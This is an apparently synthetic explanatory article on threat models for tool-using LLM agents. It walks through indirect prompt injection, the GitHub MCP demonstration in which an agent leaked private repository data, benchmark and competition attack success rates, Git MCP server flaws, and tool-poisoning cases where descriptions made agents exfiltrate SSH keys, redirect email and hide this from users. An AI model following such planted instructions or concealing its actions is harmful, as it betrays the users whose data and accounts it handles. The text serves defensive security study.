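# Threat models for LLM agents in which the attacker controls tools but not the model

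## How agents use tools, and what a threat model must state

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send a message. A model without tools suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An LLM agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Most of these actions are calls to tools, which are functions that ordinary software carries out instead of the user, such as reading a file or sending a message.

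Third parties write many of these tools and much of the text they return. A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can do, so that other people can judge whether an attack is realistic and whether a defence addresses it. In one family of threat models, the attacker has some control over an agent's tools, or over the text they return, but none over the model.

### The agent loop

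An office assistant might have four tools. The firm that built the assistant wrote three of them: `read_file` opens a document on the user's computer, `fetch_page` downloads a web page, and `send_email` sends a message from the user's account. The user installed the fourth, `clean_text`, which an outside developer wrote to remove broken lines and stray formatting from documents. The user asks the assistant to summarise the quarterly report and email the summary to Ann.

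1. The host, which is the application that runs the agent, assembles the context, meaning all the text the model sees when it chooses its next action. The host begins with the system prompt (its own standing instructions) and the description of every tool: a name, an explanatory text and a list of arguments.
2. The host adds the user's request.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it picks `read_file` and supplies the location of the report. The model executes nothing itself; it produces text that the host interprets as a call.
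4. The tool's code runs, with whatever permissions its process has on the machine.
5. The host appends the code's output to the context, and the model chooses again.

On the second pass, the report's text is in the context. The text is messy, so the model calls `clean_text` with the whole report as the argument. The report refers to a web page for the final figures, so the model calls `fetch_page`. It then writes the summary and calls `send_email` with Ann's address. After it tells the user that the job is done, the loop stops.

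The description of `clean_text` was in the context from the first step, and it would have been there even if the model had never called the tool. The tool's code never entered the context, so the model received the developer's description and the tool's output, but no information about how the tool produced that output.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) traces how harm can travel round this loop. A hostile input alters the model's reasoning, and the model calls a tool as a result. The tool changes something in the outside world, and the agent later observes that change and bases its next decision on it. An agent's error therefore affects what it does next, whereas a chatbot's error often ends with a bad answer on the screen.

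### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents and tools now connect through a common standard instead of a custom arrangement for each pair. The AI company Anthropic introduced this open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024. Under MCP, servers offer tools to agents. A server here is any program that offers tools, whether it runs on the user's own machine or remotely. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the July 2026 version of the standard, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The standard is clearly in wide use, although download counts are only a rough measure because they include automated reinstallations.

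The host's connector, which MCP calls a client, sends the server two main messages. It sends `tools/list` to get the definitions of the server's tools. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the code and returns a result. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs these messages, a definition contains a name, a description and an input schema. It may also contain a display title, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about behaviour, such as whether a tool is read-only. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's request.

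The server's author writes every part of that definition, including the hints. The protocol's maintainers note in a post on annotations that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Two smaller provisions also matter to an attacker. The list of tools may change over time, so it may no longer match the list the user approved. When a call fails, the client should pass the error text to the model so that the model can correct itself, which puts more of the server author's writing into the context.

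A person is supposed to be able to stop a tool call. The Model Context Protocol's overview equates tools with "arbitrary code execution" and asks hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before any call. Its page on tools only recommends that a human be able to refuse. In either case the host is responsible, because the protocol cannot enforce this itself.

According to the architecture page of Model Context Protocol, the full conversation also stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or "see into" other servers. This separation is a sensible precaution that restricts what `clean_text` can read, but it does little to limit what `clean_text` can write. The tool's description and outputs go into the same context as everything else, where they can influence a call to `send_email`, a tool that the developer of `clean_text` has never touched. In its guidance *Model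 Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency judges more generally that authentication, authorisation and input validation remain necessary, but that agents using MCP add risks that established defences do not adequately address.

### The loop as a formula

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the agent's choice into one line:

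> aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here aₜ is the action at step t, either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user, and f is the language model. The user prompt p is the request that began the task. The trajectory Trₜ₋₁ lists, in order, each action through step t − 1 and the observation that followed it. The memory Mₜ is text that persists across tasks, which for Siu and colleagues includes system prompts, user preferences and summaries of earlier conversations. Tool descriptions have no term of their own, but they fit most naturally under Mₜ because the host supplies them as standing text before the task begins, much as it supplies the system prompt.

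The sign ~ means that the agent samples its action from the probabilities the model assigns to possible actions, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, whereas a study of ordinary software might report only that a flaw exists.

A second equation describes what happens once the agent has chosen:

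> (Eₜ, obsₜ) = h( Eₜ₋₁, aₜ )

E is the state of the outside world, such as files, mailboxes and shopping carts. The function h takes the old state and the action and returns a new state and an observation, which becomes part of the trajectory. Siu and colleagues say little about what h consists of, but for tool calls the tool's code must be a large part of it.

In the office assistant, the trajectory is empty at the first step, and M₁ contains the system prompt and four tool descriptions. The model chooses `read_file`, and h leaves the world unchanged and returns the report's text as obs₁. By the time the model composes its email, the input to f includes one sentence written by the user and several pages written by other people.

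### Two routes past a model the attacker cannot change

The central assumption is that the attacker cannot change f. In the two equations, the attacker could then change only the text that f reads and the code in h, which runs outside f.

An attack goes through the model if it works only when the model reads the attacker's text and acts on it. This is usually indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them. When the material is a tool's description, the attack is called tool poisoning. For example, the description of `clean_text` might tell the model to first send every document to a certain address.

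An attack takes the direct route if the tool's own code carries it out when the agent calls the tool, with no further decision by the model. Suppose that `clean_text` tidies the report but also copies it to the tool developer's server. The model's only decision, to call a text-cleaning tool on an untidy text, was a good one. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between operations that tool code executes and operations that an attacker induces through the model's context. In its tests, the direct route succeeded far more often than the strongest prompt injection it was compared with.

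The two routes are kinds of attack, and one attacker may be able to use both. Whoever writes the code of `clean_text` also decides what it returns, so a single call can secretly copy the report and return a planted instruction. Siu and colleagues analyse only attackers who manipulate the agent's inputs, and exclude direct modification of code. Their second equation could represent hostile code, but their catalogue of attacks includes no examples of it.

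An attacker with no control over the model may still have access to it, but cannot alter its weights, add examples to its training data, or interfere with how it is served. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds. Adding training examples could, for instance, make the model misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. Serving covers the machines and software that run the model, its settings and filters, and the decision about which model answers.

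The assumption prevents the attacker from changing the model but does not limit what the attacker can learn about it. The attacker may buy access to the same commercial model and query it. The attacker may also know which model the victim's agent uses, since vendors often advertise it, and may practise on a similar one. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can download and study a copy without affecting the one that serves the victim. Siu and colleagues state that they assume nothing about the attacker's access to f, because an attack on the inputs is possible with or without it. Experiments are needed to determine how much such access helps.

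The assumption also matches what outside attackers can do. Anyone can put up a web page or publish a tool, but changing a deployed model requires getting into its developer's systems. Baek and colleagues point out that an adversary can redirect an agent without compromising the model, by corrupting the agent's goal or its record of progress.

### Where an outsider can enter

For the office assistant, the entrances are these.

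| Entrance | Who writes it | Place in the equations | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of `clean_text` | Its developer | Mₜ | Through the model |
| Text of the quarterly report | Anyone who drafted or edited it, such as a supplier | An observation in Tr | Through the model |
| Page that `fetch_page` downloads | The site's owner, or a visitor who can post comments there | An observation in Tr | Through the model |
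| Output of `clean_text`, error messages included | Its developer | An observation in Tr | Through the model |
| Notes the agent saved during earlier tasks | Any of these people, at an earlier date | Mₜ | Through the model |
| Code of `clean_text`, at installation or after an update | Its developer, or whoever controls its releases | h | Direct |

The table omits the user's request and the system prompt because the user is the victim in this threat model and the host is honest. A user who tries to persuade the assistant to break its own rules poses a different problem. The three tools that came with the assistant are also honest, but the table lists `read_file` and `fetch_page` as carriers because their normal operation brings strangers' text into the context.

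In this example, an attacker can't feed input to the agent through `send_email` but can use it to get data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". The MCP maintainers adopt the idea in their post on annotations and conclude that risk depends on the whole session, meaning the set of tools an agent has at the time, rather than on any single server. The office assistant has all three elements before anyone installs `clean_text`.

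Hostile code in `clean_text` needs only a network connection to pass the report on, because the model hands the report to the tool as an argument. The code's access to anything else, such as other files on the computer, depends on the permissions of its own process.

### When "delete this file" is an attack

Most of the text that an agent receives from strangers is harmless or useful, and wording alone cannot show which text is an attack. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a certain file. The instruction is legitimate if the user gives it while tidying a folder. If it appears in a web page that the agent is reading in order to write a summary, an agent that obeys it destroys data on a stranger's behalf. A filter that checks only the wording must either block the instruction in both cases or allow it in both.

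Their answer is that security belongs to an action together with its circumstances. They demand four properties.

- Task alignment: the user's objective is one the agent may pursue, and the trajectory so far serves it.
- Action alignment: the individual action serves that objective.
- Source authorization: the inputs that functioned as instructions came from authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user or a system process.
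- Data isolation: each piece of information in a tool call may, under the system's permissions, flow from where it originated to where the call sends it.

Indirect prompt injection can then be defined more narrowly than usual. It occurs when an unauthenticated source supplied the instruction and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe on a website, the agent should obey the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though the website is an unauthenticated source. Likewise, if the user asks the office assistant to carry out the clean-up list in a file, and the list contains "delete this file", the deletion is legitimate even though the instruction came from a document. The source still matters because the user's instructions set the objective, while instructions from unauthenticated sources can only be relevant or irrelevant to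 it.

Siu and colleagues' hardest example shows how much depends on judging whether an action "serves" the objective. A user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". Paying is part of ordering, so task alignment and action alignment both hold. Siu and colleagues still call the payment a violation, since only the user should decide which card to charge. Yet the formula that combines their four properties lets this case through. It requires every secure action to be aligned, but it also counts source authorization as satisfied whenever the source is authenticated *or* the action is aligned. Every aligned action therefore meets the source condition automatically, so that condition never excludes an action that action alignment would allow. Only data isolation might still block the payment, if the permissions forbid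 that flow. The definitions in words are a better guide than the formula. The office assistant would face a similar case if a line in the report asked for a copy of any summary to go to the auditors, because mailing summaries is part of the task but the user should choose the recipients.

The properties are harder to apply than to state, because checking them requires knowing which inputs caused an action, where those inputs came from and what the user meant. Siu and colleagues call the functions that would supply this information oracles and acknowledge that real systems only approximate them. The model cannot be trusted to make these judgments itself. The MCP maintainers write in their post on annotations that LLMs cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions an attacker has embedded in a page or an email.

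Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the same weakness as a failure to rank sources of instructions correctly. An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the operator who deploys it, then to the user, and least to the environment, which includes tool outputs. Most agents instead treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy. Chu calls this failure "principal trust inversion" and identifies it as the single cause of every attack on tool execution in a corpus of 116 papers. Chu coded the corpus alone, so the claim that it causes every attack deserves some caution, but it is a convincing account of how attacks pass through the model.

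It does not describe the direct route, and neither do the four properties. When the model calls `clean_text` on the report, the user is authenticated, the call serves the task, and the report is allowed to go to a tool that the user installed for this purpose. All four properties hold, but the tool's code still copies the report to a stranger. The properties apply to the action that the model chose, and the theft happens when the tool's code carries out that action.

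### The parts of a threat model

Chu characterises an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The attacker may be outside the system, able only to plant content that the agent may come across; inside it with limited rights, like a malicious user; or upstream of the victim in the supply chain. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, a gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, and a white-box attacker has full access. The goal may be to extract private data, change what the agent does or stop it working. Persistence distinguishes a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions. Chu pairs it with the delay between planting an attack and its effect, which may be zero, or may be weeks if the agent saves hostile text in its memory.

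These four do not fully specify an attacker who controls tools. Chu's supply-chain position covers compromised models, tools and frameworks, but the assumption that f is untouched allows compromised tools and excludes compromised models. Some tool suppliers may be able to change only a tool's description, and others its code. So a threat model must also state the attacker's capability, which is exactly what the attacker can write and when. It must also state what the attacker cannot touch, because readers will otherwise assume limits, and not always the ones the researchers intended.

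Kan and colleagues provide a usable template for stating a threat model. Their attacker controls the release channel of one tool, can issue any update to its code, and has complete knowledge of the tool's code and interface. The attacker does not control the agent framework, the model, the user's requests or any other tool. The tool was harmless when the user first installed it.

The last part of a threat model is the test of success. Kan and colleagues look for evidence of the forbidden operation outside the model and check separately whether the user's legitimate task was completed correctly. They do not rely on the agent's closing message, which can be true even when the attack has succeeded. After the theft in `clean_text`, for example, the office assistant would truthfully report that it had mailed the summary to Ann. The choice of test also affects the reported success rates on the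 other route. A study that counts a success when the model *attempts* to send a file will report a higher rate than one that counts only files that arrive, even if the two attacks are identical. Baek and colleagues reviewed 22 experimental studies that had released code, prompts or data, and found that differing assumptions about the attacker and differing measures of success made the results hard to compare.

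A complete threat model might describe the developer of `clean_text` as follows. The developer is part of the supply chain and controls the tool's description, code, output and updates. The developer knows the tool thoroughly, can guess which model the assistant uses, and wants the contents of users' documents, which the tool can keep collecting as long as it stays installed. The developer cannot alter the model, the host, the user's request or the other three tools. The attack succeeds when a document reaches a server the developer controls. If the developer did not control the code, the attack could succeed only by persuading the model. Without control of the description and output either, the developer could only put text on a page that a benign `fetch_page` might later download.

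## The attacker writes only content that an honest tool fetches

An outsider who can only write a web page, an email or a bug report has less control over an agent than any supplier of its tools. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a similar attacker, who can write or influence only the documents an agent retrieves and the outputs of its tools. If the tools are also honest, the attacker can only leave text somewhere and wait for a tool to copy it into the agent's context.

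### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which may be public or private. On a public repository, anyone can file an issue (a bug report or a request) and read pull requests (proposed changes to the code). GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and open pull requests from the user's account.

The attack in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used only these ordinary functions. In May 2025 the security firm set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. It connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus. Then, acting as an outsider, it filed an issue on the Pacman repository that contained instructions for the agent.

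| What happens | Permission used |
|---|---|
| An outsider files the issue | GitHub lets anyone file issues on a public repository |
| The user asks the agent to look at the open issues | The user's own authority over the agent |
| The agent fetches the issues, and their text enters the context | Read access to the public repository |
| The agent follows the planted instructions and reads the private repositories | The account's read access to its private repositories |
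| The agent opens a pull request on the Pacman repository and puts the private data in it | The account's right to propose changes |
| The outsider reads the pull request | Anyone can read a public repository |

The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

GitHub accepted an issue from a stranger, as public issue lists are meant to, and the server returned the issue's text accurately, so the attacker did not have to break into anything. Invariant Labs stress that the server's code has no flaw for GitHub to patch. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also finds no bug in the server, and attributes the exposure to the agent working through the user's account, which lets it open whatever the user can open. The model misjudged whose instructions to follow. By the criteria of Siu and colleagues, reading the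 private repositories did not serve the user's request, the instruction came from an unauthenticated source, and the data flowed from a private place to a public one.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes this case as an example of his "lethal trifecta". A single server gave the agent access to private data, text written by strangers and a way to publish, whereas the office assistant needed several tools for the same combination.

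The user could in principle have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session. That would have blocked this theft, which required moving data from one repository to another, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two.

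The demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but it used one model and an account that the researchers had prepared, and it gives no success rate.

### From the first attacks to AgentDojo

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues had described indirect prompt injection two years earlier, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). Previous work had concentrated on users who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues saw that when an application retrieves text, whoever wrote that text can insert such instructions too, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

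*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) turned the idea into a repeatable test. It simulates settings such as a workplace, a bank and a travel agency, with honest tools for each. Every security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and places the attacker's text where a tool will return it during the task, for instance in the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether money was transferred to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests.

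AgentDojo separately measures how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

A single score would hide defences that stop attacks by making the agent nearly useless. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, stopped slightly more attacks than a rival method called PIPETTE. But the agent using PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

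The early AgentDojo scores are out of date. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues reported that models solved fewer than two-thirds of the tasks even without an attack, and that planted instructions succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than a quarter of cases. A detector reduced that to 8%. Researchers still use the test to evaluate defences such as CaMeL, which restricts what an agent may do with untrusted data. Standard attacks now succeed in less than 0.5% of AgentDojo attempts against two small models trained with PIPETTE, according to Help Net Security. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases chosen because they were known to be weak.

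Old attacks still work in some settings. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, the average success rate across undefended models was 19.6% when judged by a language model and 15.4% when judged by fixed rules. Open refusals were rare, at most 1% for any model, so an agent that resists an injection usually does so without telling the user about it.

### The public competition

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that a fixed list of attacks cannot represent someone who studies the target and tries again. It recommends contests in which people attack real models. The security firm Gray Swan had already run a broad contest of this kind, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker is the user, who persuades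 an AI medical assistant to reveal another patient's records.

In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants controlled only the text that an agent reads while doing someone else's task. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers took part in the project. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week round in which 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026.

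Each of the 41 scenarios gave the participant a conversation already under way and a gap to fill in one piece of outside material, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the participant had to plant text in a marketing email that would make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

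Participants knew far more than most outsiders would. They could see the whole conversation up to that point, the exact tool call they had to cause, and which tools the agent had used, though not the full definitions. They also saw the agent's response and could revise their text for the next attempt. Once they submitted the text, they could do nothing more in that attempt. The agent then had one turn to finish, with as many tool calls as it needed.

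In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the harmful action had occurred and a language model judged that the agent's closing message gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with ordinary tools (4.82%) than against agents that operate a screen (3.13%) or write code (2.51%).

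These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants sent to the judges after seeing the agent's response. The percentages depend as much on the concealment condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on its closing message.

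Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the danger from a single turn, because real attackers know less. The point about knowledge is reasonable, but a thief who has already received the file may not care whether the user finds out, and the published rates are too low for that attacker.

The contest also tested whether attacks developed on one model work on another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model with published weights, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who tests only on an easily fooled substitute may therefore learn little about a robust target. However, some texts worked widely, including one template that, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on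 nine models.

### What developers report in 2026

AI developers publish injection test results in system cards, the documents released with a model. Many figures come from Gray Swan's attacks, but the tests differ in who attacks, how often, and whether the host's safeguards are on.

Anthropic included prompt injection tests in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card's comparison of models on Gray Swan's benchmark, which gives an attacker up to 15 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the test material as 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios. This fixed pool suggests that nobody rewrote the attacks in response to Opus 5.

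VentureBeat reports a test of the previous model, Opus 4.8, in which attackers could adapt. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to hijack the model while it wrote code. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results that OpenAI added to its card in August. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which retells a TechCrunch report, gives an outside measurement of Google's newest models from December.

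| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding; adaptive attacker, one attempt | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% in one attempt; 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 3.70%; none with safeguards | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier |
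| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker, December | 2.3% within 15 attacks | iAfrica |

Both figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are correct. They differ because they come from different attacks and allow different numbers of tries. OpenAI's results also show that an attack's success depends greatly on where the instructions enter, since those typed directly into the chat beat the same model only about 0.05% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), on the trade site Auton AI News, gives a newer figure. If that score is the share of attacks resisted, 2.87% succeeded, but the figure is second-hand and the test may not match August's.

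Comparing Opus 5 with Gemini 4 Argon is also risky, even though the attacker got 15 tries against each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mentions a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark in its December change log, so the two models may have faced different attacks. The December results are easier to compare with each other, and they differ widely. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which at least prevents developers from training on them.

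The browser result for Opus 5 attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios, and notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Opus 5 achieved this result with Anthropic's safeguards, which inspect what the model reads and review risky actions before they run. Some attacks succeeded without them. A company that installs the same model in its own agent without equivalent checks should expect an attack success rate closer to the one without safeguards.

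Even for one model without safeguards, the attack success rate varies by task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose that an attack succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is

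> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% over ten attempts and 95% over 300. A success rate that looks negligible for one email can therefore be a serious risk for someone whose agent reads thousands.

Measured success rates rise more slowly than this. In a 2025 Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. On the July 2026 benchmark, Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5% for one attempt would imply about 7.2% within 15 independent attempts, but the rate given in the card is 5.5%.

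The main reason is that the average doesn't show how success rates differ between targets. If an attack always succeeds in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario still has only a 1% chance of success. Real scenarios differ less sharply, but any variation between them makes the cumulative success rate lower than the formula gives.

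Success rates vary with the attack text as well as the scenario. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again, although these models had very low average attack success rates. Reusing an effective text is therefore far more likely to succeed than the average suggests, while repeating an ineffective one rarely helps. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured the effect on a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Attempts with varied prompts were close to independent, and ten of them gave an estimated 99.6% chance of success, compared with 93.6% for ten repetitions of one prompt. The gap is modest because even one prompt often fooled this model.

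Automated attack tools also tend to produce variations of the same attack. Help Net Security describes two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which researchers ran against the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack. Its worst result was 47.5%, against 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers partly attribute this to such tools finding one successful trick and repeatedly rewording it. The comparison covered only 40 difficult tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups.

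However, an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could succeed more often than a formula based on the first few predicts. A participant in the public competition who saw a near miss could improve the next text, and Dziemian and colleagues think that sudden rises in the number of successes against some models may mark the discovery of a good strategy. Most outsiders do not get this kind of feedback. Whoever filed the Pacman issue would learn of a success when the pull request appeared, but would learn almost nothing from a failure.

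### When the honest tool has a bug

The GitHub server worked as intended, but a programming error in an honest tool can give the same outsider more ways to attack. Anthropic publishes an MCP server, `mcp-server-git`, for Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. The server is meant as a reference for developers writing their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports three flaws the security firm Cyata found in it (CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145).

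The server did not properly check which directory a call referred to, so even if a user configured it for one repository, it would operate on any directory on the machine that a call named. It also passed some arguments to Git without sanitizing them, so a call meant to compare two versions of a file could overwrite a file instead. An attacker could misuse the function that creates a new repository to delete files or, combined with a second server that writes files, to run their own code.

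The attacker still had to get the model to make an unusual tool call. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a hostile README file, issue or web page was enough, without a password or access to the computer. The server then carried out the call, which a sound server would have rejected. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the attacker influenced the action aₜ, and a mistake in h increased what that action could do to the world.

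The flaws could bring private files into the model's context, but sending them out would take another tool. Default installations of every version before December 8, 2025 were affected. Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025 and released fixes in December. It could patch the flaws because they were in the tool's code. The fixes removed the extra access but did not make the model harder to manipulate.

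### What limits this attacker

Planted text has no effect until an agent reads it. Someone who writes a tool's description can count on that, but an outsider must plant the text somewhere agents might visit. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two searches of the public web, by Google and the security company Forcepoint, that found people planting such text. Google found pranks and harmless requests alongside attempts to steal passwords for software services or delete files, and counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The searches did not measure how often agents obeyed the planted text.

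The outsider also does not know what the user will ask. The competition removed this difficulty by showing participants the conversation, which probably explains much of the gap between its results and everyday risk. But the outsider can often guess the task from where the content is placed. Anyone who files an issue on a public repository can expect that an agent reading it is working for a maintainer and probably has access to the maintainer's account. The task is harder to guess for an agent reading a web page. One text that Forcepoint found gave complete instructions for a PayPal payment, which are useless unless the agent that reads them can make payments.

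The attacker's main limit is that they have no permissions of their own and can use only the agent's. Forcepoint's researchers rate a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk, and one that can send email, run commands or make payments as a valuable target. The Pacman issue would have gained the attacker nothing if the agent had been restricted to the public repository. The Git flaws show that this limit depends on what the tools actually do when called, which may be more than the user believes they have allowed.

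## The attacker writes a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave tool poisoning its name in April, a month before the firm's GitHub demonstration. In its main example, the code of a tool called `add` only added two numbers, but the tool's description told the model to read two private files first and pass their contents in an extra argument called `sidenote`. One of the files was an SSH key, which lets anyone who has it log in to the user's other machines. The description also told the model to cover this up with a friendly explanation of arithmetic. When Invariant Labs connected the tool to Cursor, a popular programming assistant, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the hostile server in its call to `add`.

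Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog appeared to show only a request to add two numbers. The dialog shortened the arguments, and the key did not appear even when the user expanded it.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered `add`. The description of `add` gave a false technical reason why all email had to go to an address the attacker controlled. The agent then sent every email there, even when the user had named another recipient, and never mentioned the change. The attack worked without the agent having to call `add`.

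### Why an unused tool can do harm

A model has to read about all of its tools to choose between them, so the description of `clean_text` was in the office assistant's context from the start, whether or not the model ever called the tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol does not check this free text, and that the input schema can hold more of it in the description of each argument.

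A tool's description can affect how the model uses other tools, because nothing in the context limits it to its own. A host could try to forbid descriptions that mention other tools, but honest developers write them too. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers and found at least six that sensibly direct the model to another tool, for instance one better suited to text files. A model that ignored all such advice would use tools badly.

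Willison links the problem to an older kind of flaw, the "confused deputy", in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The attacker who wrote `add` has no right to send email from the user's account, but needs only to influence the agent, which does.

Unlike the stranger who filed the Pacman issue, this attacker needs someone to install the tool, but then reaches the model in every session. The attacker can't foresee the user's requests either, so must write an instruction that takes effect when a suitable request comes.

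### Three patterns of attack

Invariant Labs had shown that the attack was possible in one application. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it worked across many models. The benchmark uses 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools between them. For each server, language models drafted poisoned descriptions that would exploit the server's existing tools. After people checked the drafts, the benchmark contained 1,348 test cases (an earlier version had 1,312). Each case pairs a harmless user request with one poisoned tool and follows one of three patterns.

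| Pattern | What the user asks for | What the planted rule makes the model do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit trigger | Something the poisoned tool claims to supply, such as the time | Read a private key with an honest file tool before answering |
| Implicit trigger | Something an honest tool does, such as creating a file | Read the private key first, as a supposed security check |
| Altered arguments | Something an honest tool does, such as sending an email | Call the right tool, but with the attacker's address as the recipient |

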